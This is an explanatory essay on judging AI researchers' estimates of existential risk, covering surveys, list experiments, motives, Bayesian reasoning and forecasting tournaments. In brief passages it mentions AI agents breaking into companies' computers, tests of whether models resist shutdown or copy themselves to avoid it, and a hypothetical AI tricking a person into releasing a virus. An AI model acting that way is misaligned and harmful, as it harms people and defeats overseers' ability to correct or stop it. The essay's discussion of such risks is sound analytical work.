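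Field's industry averages are all multiples of one-fourteenth and his safety averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so the figures appear to come from 14 people in industry and seven in safety. For a group of 14, the margin of error is about 0.6 points, twice the gap between industry and academia. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to be sampling error, but people become safety researchers largely because they are already worried about AI.

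"Industry" is also a poor proxy for frontier labs, because it includes people like an engineer who builds fraud detection for a bank, whose employer has no particular interest in what she thinks about extinction. The private views of researchers at the leading AI companies would be the most interesting, but Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks these researchers were probably under-represented in 2024, because their companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it draws its sample.

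Interviews can reveal researchers' private views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Nearly a year later, more than a thousand lab employees gave the same development as their reason for signing "Pacing the Frontier", which suggests that some of the concern in that letter predated it. But 25 people can't represent thousands, and they may have adjusted their answers to suit the interviewers, one of whom, David Krueger, had suggested the one-sentence format of the 2023 extinction statement.

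Comparing anonymous answers with named ones doesn't show how candid researchers are, because the named speakers are people who wanted to speak. Neel Nanda put the risk at 10% or more under his own name, and the anonymous median is 10%, but this similarity doesn't show that other researchers are hiding nothing. A proper test would promise anonymity to a random half of a group of researchers and tell the other half that their names would appear beside their answers. Any difference between the halves, beyond what chance would produce, would then be due to the names.

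### The list experiment

Some people don't trust a survey's promise of anonymity. An employee who has seen her company's exit paperwork might suspect that the link could identify her, particularly if the survey also asks for her job title and the year she joined. Social scientists address this problem with the list experiment, which hides each person's answer even from the organisers.

Suppose researchers want to know how many lab employees think their company should stop training more powerful models. They randomly divide 1,000 employees into two groups of 500. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a conference paper this year" and "I cycle to work". The second group sees the same four plus a fifth, "I think my company should stop training more powerful models". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them, not which ones.

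An employee who answers "two" doesn't reveal which statements she agrees with. Because employees are assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the same number of harmless statements on average, so any difference between their averages comes from the extra statement. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.2, the difference of 0.4 implies that 40% of employees want their company to stop.

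This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is

√(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.063

and the 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 12 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 52%. A direct question to 500 people would have a margin of about 4 points, and a list experiment would need more than 4,000 people in each group to match it. If a lab with 5,000 employees had a response rate of 10%, each group would have 250 people and the margin would be over 17 points.

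To find out how many people hide their view, the organisers would also have to ask another 500 employees directly. If 25% of them said the company should stop, the apparent gap between private and admitted opinion would be 15 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. That would be just enough to suggest that some people were hiding their view, but not to estimate how many.

The method can fail in other ways. An employee reveals her belief if all five statements are true for her and she answers "five", so organisers should choose harmless statements that rarely all apply to one person. The extra statement may startle people into counting the others differently. The list also can't reveal beliefs that people don't admit to themselves, or include people who delete the invitation.

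AI Impacts, Field and the London team all asked their questions directly. A list experiment on extinction might not find much, because OpenAI's Joshua Achiam said in 2024 that staff there discussed p(doom) freely in public. Views that criticise an employer or contradict its leaders would be better subjects. At Meta in 2023 that might have been "I think AI could cause human extinction", and at Anthropic in late 2026 it might be "I think my company's warnings about extinction are exaggerated". A survey that tested only the first kind of statement could find hidden alarm but would miss hidden scepticism.

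## Telling political influence apart from evidence

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a researcher who had worked on AI alignment, published the essay *The AI Timelines Scam* on LessWrong. "Timelines" are forecasts of when AI will match people at nearly all intellectual work, a stage many call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Taylor argued that people were predicting AGI would arrive soon mainly because such predictions benefited them.

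She described several incentives. It is easier to raise money for a project that promises results soon than for one that promises them in fifty years. Fear that DeepMind or China would build AGI first, and carelessly, gave people an excuse to build it themselves and a reason to discuss strategy in private, where outsiders couldn't check their arguments. She mentioned an organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret to avoid helping anyone build it sooner. She also cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected machines to overtake people within a decade. Finally, she pointed to the hostility that the psychologist Gary Marcus met on Twitter when he criticised the dominant approach to AI.

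Scott Alexander replied in the comments, objecting to the word "scam" for what might be honest reasoning with an unconscious bias. He agreed that business was probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, and that nobody had been relying on executives' opinions anyway. His main complaint was that she had examined only one side. He compared this to calling the Democratic Party a scam because families, demographics and advertisements bias people towards it, without mentioning that the same things bias people towards the Republicans. He thought somebody could write an equally persuasive essay about the pressures towards long timelines, so hers gave readers no reason to change their minds.

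Taylor answered that she couldn't have written that other essay without lying. She added that courts let one side make its case at a time, and that some cases turn out stronger than others. But she accepted that there was pressure towards mainstream opinion, which then favoured fairly long timelines. Other commenters described this pressure. Researchers who had lived through the "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdrew, feared that excitement would make the field lose its money and credibility again, and caution sounded more scientific. One of Marcus's critics, whom Taylor had quoted as an example of the pressure towards short timelines, wrote that he was considerably more sceptical about AGI than Marcus.

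Alexander made the stronger argument in this exchange, and later events have counted against Taylor's conclusion. In 2019 the best-known language model, GPT-2, could write a few coherent paragraphs. Seven years later AI agents were breaking into companies' computers and writing much of the software at the labs that made them. One commenter who had expected public enthusiasm to collapse returned to the thread after six years and admitted that the boosters had been broadly right about AI's importance, whatever their incentives.

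This doesn't show that Taylor was wrong about the incentives. Some executives may have exaggerated in 2019 for the reasons she gave, and a 20-year forecast from that year runs until 2039. She also wrote that she would have written a different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for short timelines convincing. Her opinion therefore depended more on a technical judgment than on the motives that most of the essay discussed, and that judgment looks worse now than it did then.

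### What a motive does to a warning

A claim can be true even if the speaker has a motive for making it. An estate agent who earns a commission on a sale may be right that a wall is dry. But the more likely he is to call a wall dry whether or not it is, the less a buyer learns from hearing him say so.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the discount. Suppose a listener thinks the chances are even that a researcher is privately worried about extinction. If a worried researcher would issue a public warning with probability *a* and an unworried one with probability *b*, then after hearing a warning the listener should believe that the researcher is worried with probability

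*a* / (*a* + *b*)

In a hypothetical group of 200 researchers, 100 are worried about existential risk from AI. Without pressure, 80 of the worried and 10 of the unworried give warnings, so 89% of the warnings are sincere, meaning that they come from worried researchers. If their employer rewards warnings, 95 of the worried and 60 of the unworried give them, and 61% are sincere. If their employer punishes warnings, 30 of the worried and 2 of the unworried give them, and 94% are sincere.

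| Pressure on the speaker | Warns if worried | Warns if not worried | Chance of worry after a warning | Chance of worry after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% | 18% |
| Reward for alarm | 0.95 | 0.6 | 61% | 11% |
| Punishment for alarm | 0.3 | 0.02 | 94% | 42% |

The last column, which covers silence, matters as much as the one before it. If a company punishes alarm, hearing nothing from someone should lower a listener's estimate of the chance that they are worried only from 50% to 42%. Silence is strong evidence that someone isn't worried if the company rewards alarm, because almost everyone who was worried would have said so.

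Even the rewarded speaker's warning raised the probability. A motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, if worried and unworried people would be equally likely to give it, but it can't make the warning evidence of safety, which would require unworried people to warn more often than worried ones. Someone who hears that a chief executive profits from fear may reasonably ignore his warnings, but has no reason to become less worried about AI than before he spoke. The same calculation applies to reassurance.

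Listeners often don't know whether political pressure encourages or discourages warnings. If the reward and the punishment in the table are equally likely, a warning should raise to 67% the probability that the speaker is worried.

Nobody has measured the numbers in the table, and people who argue about AI tend to assume whatever suits them. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes people disagreeing about what to infer from the fact that many of the most frightened people are building the technology. Some conclude that the danger must be serious, and others that the companies want an excuse to slow down a ruinously expensive race. Anyone who thinks a cynical company and a frightened one would talk the same way should not treat the talk as evidence for either view, and needs to look for something the two would do differently. In 2019, Alexander suggested asking AI researchers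 what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Their answers would give at least a rough idea of which row of the table they belong in.

### From a sincere belief to a true one

A listener wants to know whether the danger is serious, not only whether the speaker is worried. Suppose she also thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is serious, and that a researcher's private opinion on this question is right 70% of the time. If she knew for certain that a researcher was worried, she should raise her estimate to 70%. A warning from a researcher under no pressure should raise it only to 66%, because he might not mean it. A warning should raise it to 55% if the researcher is rewarded for alarm, and to about 68% if he is punished for it.

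People spent much of September 2026 arguing about whether Jacob Coxon, who gave up his unvested shares when he resigned from Anthropic, meant what he said. In this example, being certain that he did would leave a listener only four points more confident in his warning than she would be in an ordinary one. How good his judgment is matters far more. If researchers' opinions about extinction were right only 52% of the time, even a perfectly sincere warning would raise her confidence only from 50% to 52%.

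A researcher may judge one part of the question very well and another poorly. Marcus complained that most of the insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields where they imagine it starting, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* agreed with him. Biology is one such field. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, was more doubtful. He compared making such a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, in which one misplaced piece ruins everything. Xing knows far more than Larsen about viruses, but neither has experience with an AI as capable as the one Larsen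 describes.

Somebody who trains language models can therefore judge well how fast they are improving, but is roughly a layman on whether a plague could kill everybody. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the public overlooks this distinction and assumes that AI developers must know best. This doesn't mean the public should trust the critics more, since many of them know no more about viruses than the developers do, and less about the models.

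Listeners also have to decide how much to add for each further voice. If each researcher is right 70% of the time and they form their opinions independently, three worried researchers should move our listener from even odds to 93%, and ten should make her almost certain. If all ten were convinced by the same book, she should stay at 70%. Most real groups are somewhere between. There is a simple formula for averaging *n* numerical estimates whose errors are equally large and share a correlation of *ρ* with one another. Their average is as accurate as that of

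*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.3, ten estimates are worth about 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 3.3. Adding another million people would make almost no difference.

Nobody knows how correlated AI researchers' opinions are, but the correlation is unlikely to be small. Talking Points Memo mocks a "very strange niche community" in which everybody has chosen a personal probability of extinction, and questions where the numbers come from. Many of these people have read the same few books, worked at the same few companies and argued with one another for years. Many sceptics likewise repeat arguments that Yann LeCun made first. A listener would learn more from a second person who had reached the same opinion independently than from fifty more names on a letter.

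Secrecy makes it hard to trace how people reached their beliefs. A commenter on Taylor's essay suggested a partial remedy for people who think their technical reasons are too dangerous to publish. They could still publish their forecast and say how much of it depends on reasons they won't share and how much on arguments anyone can check.

### Tests that an outsider can use

The most popular test is whether a statement goes against the speaker's interests. It works well when the harm to the speaker is large and clear in advance, but an imaginative critic can usually find a hidden benefit afterwards. For example, Coxon lost his shares but gained an audience of millions, and Anthropic's warnings please the company's customers even though they annoy the White House. The test is fairer if the person using it writes down which statement would hurt the speaker before finding out what the speaker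 said.

A speaker's motives depend on what he thinks his interests are, and he may be mistaken. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, told The Irish Times (*If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, 2026) that many technology executives may think their fortunes and bunkers protect them more than they do. Someone who expects to survive the disaster has less reason to avoid causing it and less reason to lie about it.

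Statements that sound alike can also differ in how much they require a company to give up. The former lab researcher Geoffrey Irving thought that the chief executives' call for a joint slowdown in September 2026 asked too little. According to SMARTmania, he said the companies exaggerate the coordination problem, since any of them could stop on its own. A company that calls for a joint slowdown gives up almost nothing unless the others agree, but it would lose a great deal by stopping alone, and none has done so for long.

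A second test is whether someone's view stays the same after they change employers, as LeCun's did when he left Meta. Geoffrey Hinton also passes. More than three years after he left Google, he told the BBC that a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable", though Harford notes that he also admitted "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". But the test can detect only pressure that has stopped, and Hinton has spent those three years under a new pressure, from audiences who came to hear his warnings.

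The test also needs a record of the person's views from before the move. Heidy Khlaaf was a safety engineer at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, where her scepticism about existential risk suits her employer. That hardly matters if she was equally sceptical at OpenAI. If she wasn't, someone would have to find out what changed her mind. The most convincing case would be a person who moved from an organisation that rewards alarm to one that punishes it and kept saying the same thing. Such people are rare because most people look for employers who agree with them.

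Dates can help too. If evidence changes people's beliefs, the changes should follow new results, and if politics does, they should follow elections and speeches. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, describes how forecasts of AGI moved sharply closer in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, and moved away again later in 2025. An update to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, a written version of the same podcast episode, adds that many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent explosion of progress in early 2026. (80,000 Hours is a careers charity that has long encouraged people to work on AI risk.)

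American politics doesn't explain this pattern. Officials in Washington were hostile to talk of AI safety throughout 2025, so pressure from them should have pushed forecasts in one direction and kept them there. The first change followed a technical surprise. But 80,000 Hours observes that AI "has neither gone to the moon nor has it hit a wall", and has become a bit more useful every month. If progress was that steady, opinion changed more than the evidence did, probably in part because people followed one another.

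Political influences and new evidence often arrive together, which makes it hard to tell which one prompted a statement. When Paul Christiano gave the warning that Chivers reported in September 2026, he had just joined OpenAI's board, and the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation were both recent. A new model can cause the same difficulty, because it brings its maker new evidence and new investors in the same week.

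### Records of past predictions

Of these tests, only a forecaster's record directly measures judgment rather than sincerity, but it is easy to abuse. Harford recalls Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who thought he could apply Newton's physics to the economy. His method didn't work especially well, but he advertised his successes heavily and prospered. A record isn't much use unless it includes all of a person's predictions, and few people in the AI debate have published a complete one.

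Alexander applied the test to Steven Pinker in 2026. By his account, Pinker suggested as early as 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI was unlikely to become much more intelligent, and has taken a similar view of each new model since. Alexander was writing as an angry opponent and chose the quotations himself, so they are worth checking. If he is right, Pinker's doubts about the next model deserve little weight. Pinker also doubts that a clever machine would want to harm anyone, but that is a separate question, and neither man has a track record on it.

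Enthusiasts have also made bad forecasts. A participant in a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that in almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk promised fully autonomous cars within about a year. Forecasters who keep predicting that something is the same number of years away probably aren't responding to evidence.

AI researchers as a group have predicted some advances too early and others too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their survey forecasts with what had happened by 2023. They expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2026, but it could by 2021. They predicted exactly when AI would write a passable high-school essay. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021, but none could by 2023. If they had been exaggerating to raise money, all three forecasts should have been too early.

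Another mistake is more direct evidence against Taylor's theory. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a forecast called Bio Anchors, which estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing the computing power needed to train it with various biological processes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2023 revision that accounted for AI speeding up its own development moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, and even 2043 now feels late. If an interest in causing alarm had distorted the estimate, it should have been too early.

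Cotra may have leaned toward a later date to seem respectable. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* worries that forecasters must choose between numbers too absurd for anybody to believe and numbers softened until they are useless. Softening is very hard to prove in a particular case, because an honest forecaster with a cautious model would have published the same date. It is also too early to say whose forecasts are more accurate. Dario Amodei has talked of a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027, and if such forecasts prove much too short, Cotra's will look better than it does today.

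Even a complete and excellent forecasting record is little evidence that someone estimates tiny probabilities well. The usual scoring rule penalises forecasters by the square of the gap between the probability they gave and what happened (counted as 1 or 0). Suppose each of 100 rare disasters has a true chance of 1 in 10,000, and a forecaster says 1% every time, exaggerating the danger a hundredfold. Across all 100 questions, the exaggeration adds only about 0.01 points to her expected penalty, too little for anyone to notice in her score. Giving a 60% chance in a single election that was really a toss-up would add the same amount.

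### The forecasting tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, began a study of existential risk. It gave 169 people several months to forecast disasters, explain their reasoning and try to persuade one another. Hindustan Times' *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reports that 89 of them were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on questions such as elections and wars. Another 65 were experts in AI, nuclear weapons or biology, and 15 studied extinction in general. The study defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction as no more than 5,000 people surviving.

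| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts, who supplied the expert figures in the last two rows, gave a probability of extinction by AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. The two groups argued for months, with rewards for being persuasive, but their estimates barely converged.

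One reader suggested motive as an explanation, saying that a safety researcher's job and status depend on the danger being large. Another replied that this explanation was too easy to reverse, since AI developers gain from calling the danger small. Selection could also work both ways, because people who think the risk is tiny seldom become AI safety researchers, and a superforecaster who became alarmed might have left forecasting to work on AI.

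In the tournament, superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about natural pandemics, which counts against the idea that experts simply inflate the risks they study. Disease experts need funding as much as AI experts do, so if money explains the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI risk, we would expect a similar gap on natural pandemics.

The superforecasters' reputation may not carry over to AI. Another participant in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, who was defending short timelines, gave their estimates little weight, arguing that they had answered before ChatGPT came out, had been badly wrong about computing power, didn't seem to know much about AI, and had earned their title on short-term political questions. The institute later reported that they had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while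 the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had been too sceptical of its progress, the superforecasters more so.

In 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 22 people for eight weeks. Half were experts concerned about AI and half were sceptics. One of the sceptical experts told Astral Codex Ten that the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Neither side moved far towards the other. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

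The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent tester would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one point.

According to the institute, each side could explain the other's arguments, so the disagreement didn't come from misunderstanding. Different expectations for the next few years weren't the main cause either. The sceptics expected really powerful AI to take much longer to arrive, and they thought people would adapt to it as they had to other technologies. They also thought that anyone predicting something unprecedented needed very strong evidence, whereas the concerned group thought that creating something more intelligent than ourselves was dangerous until proven otherwise.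 The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity, such as by causing a collapse in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%.

Such a gap can last even if nobody is biased. Suppose both sides see a piece of evidence and agree that it is ten times as likely if AI is going to destroy humanity as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the sceptics should move from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the concerned group from 20% to about 71%. Both groups have updated correctly on the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to 70. An observer might easily accuse the sceptics of ignoring the evidence, or the concerned group of panicking.

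### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasters have little expertise on existential risk from AI for political influence to corrupt. In September 2026 they reposted their 2024 essay on AI as Normal Technology because, they wrote, estimates of the risk were no more rigorous than before. They examine how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can count past accidents by similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. People have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't infer from any of these whether a superintelligence would escape control. An astronomer can calculate the risk from asteroids because physics supplies a reliable model of how they move, but there is no such model of AI. That leaves subjective judgment, and they consider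 estimates from people at frontier labs to be guesses too.

They object to governments using these particular numbers, not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's other projects. A government that restricts the release of open models must be able to explain why to the people who lose by it, and citing an expert's estimate of 10% doesn't do that.

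In their follow-up for AI as Normal Technology, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the public was offered only two explanations for the warnings of September 2026, either that the danger was real and imminent or that the warnings were a trick. They say few people considered that the warnings might be "sincere but simply wrong". They think the safety community's response to Coxon was so unanimous that it looked coordinated, but they don't believe it was. This is a generous reading from two of the community's best-known critics, and it makes all the tests of sincerity irrelevant, because they would concede sincerity at the start.

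Khlaaf makes a related objection in Scripps News, that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Hubinger's estimate is hard to refute, because if everyone is alive in 2036, a person who gave extinction a 10% chance can say that the likelier outcome happened. But parts of the argument are easier to test, such as whether models resist shutdown or whether novices can make a virus with a model's help, and testers have been checking some of these for years.

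The strongest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about AI rather than probability. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to an earlier essay of theirs, predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself so quickly that any list of things it can't do will become irrelevant. If so, waiting for a validated method would take too long. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask what justifies this forecast too. *AI is not normal technology* argues that events have already refuted, or soon will refute, some of their predictions about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion.

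Harford reports that the AI forecasters in Tetlock's new project put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2030 at less than 0.5%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. These forecasters have no salaries or reputations to protect, but they are hardly independent of human motives. They learned from text that people wrote, and companies with an interest in the answer trained many of the models that such projects use.

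Experts' estimates remain far apart. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania found that experts' 2022 forecasts were spread fairly evenly between 0.1% and 100% on a logarithmic scale, meaning that roughly as many fell between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%. Véliz concludes from similar figures that "we are clueless". She thinks the superforecasters are probably closest, but that we can't learn much about the world from the predictions.

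Two readers of Hanania's article pointed out that a government may not need to settle the argument. One thought that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, since both are far too high and the aim would be to make either many times smaller. This would not persuade somebody whose estimate is one in a million. The other noticed that an optimistic forecast may already assume that governments will step in. If a forecaster says 1% because she expects strict regulation, her estimate does not imply that the regulation is unnecessary, and it would no longer hold if a minister cancelled the regulation because of that estimate.
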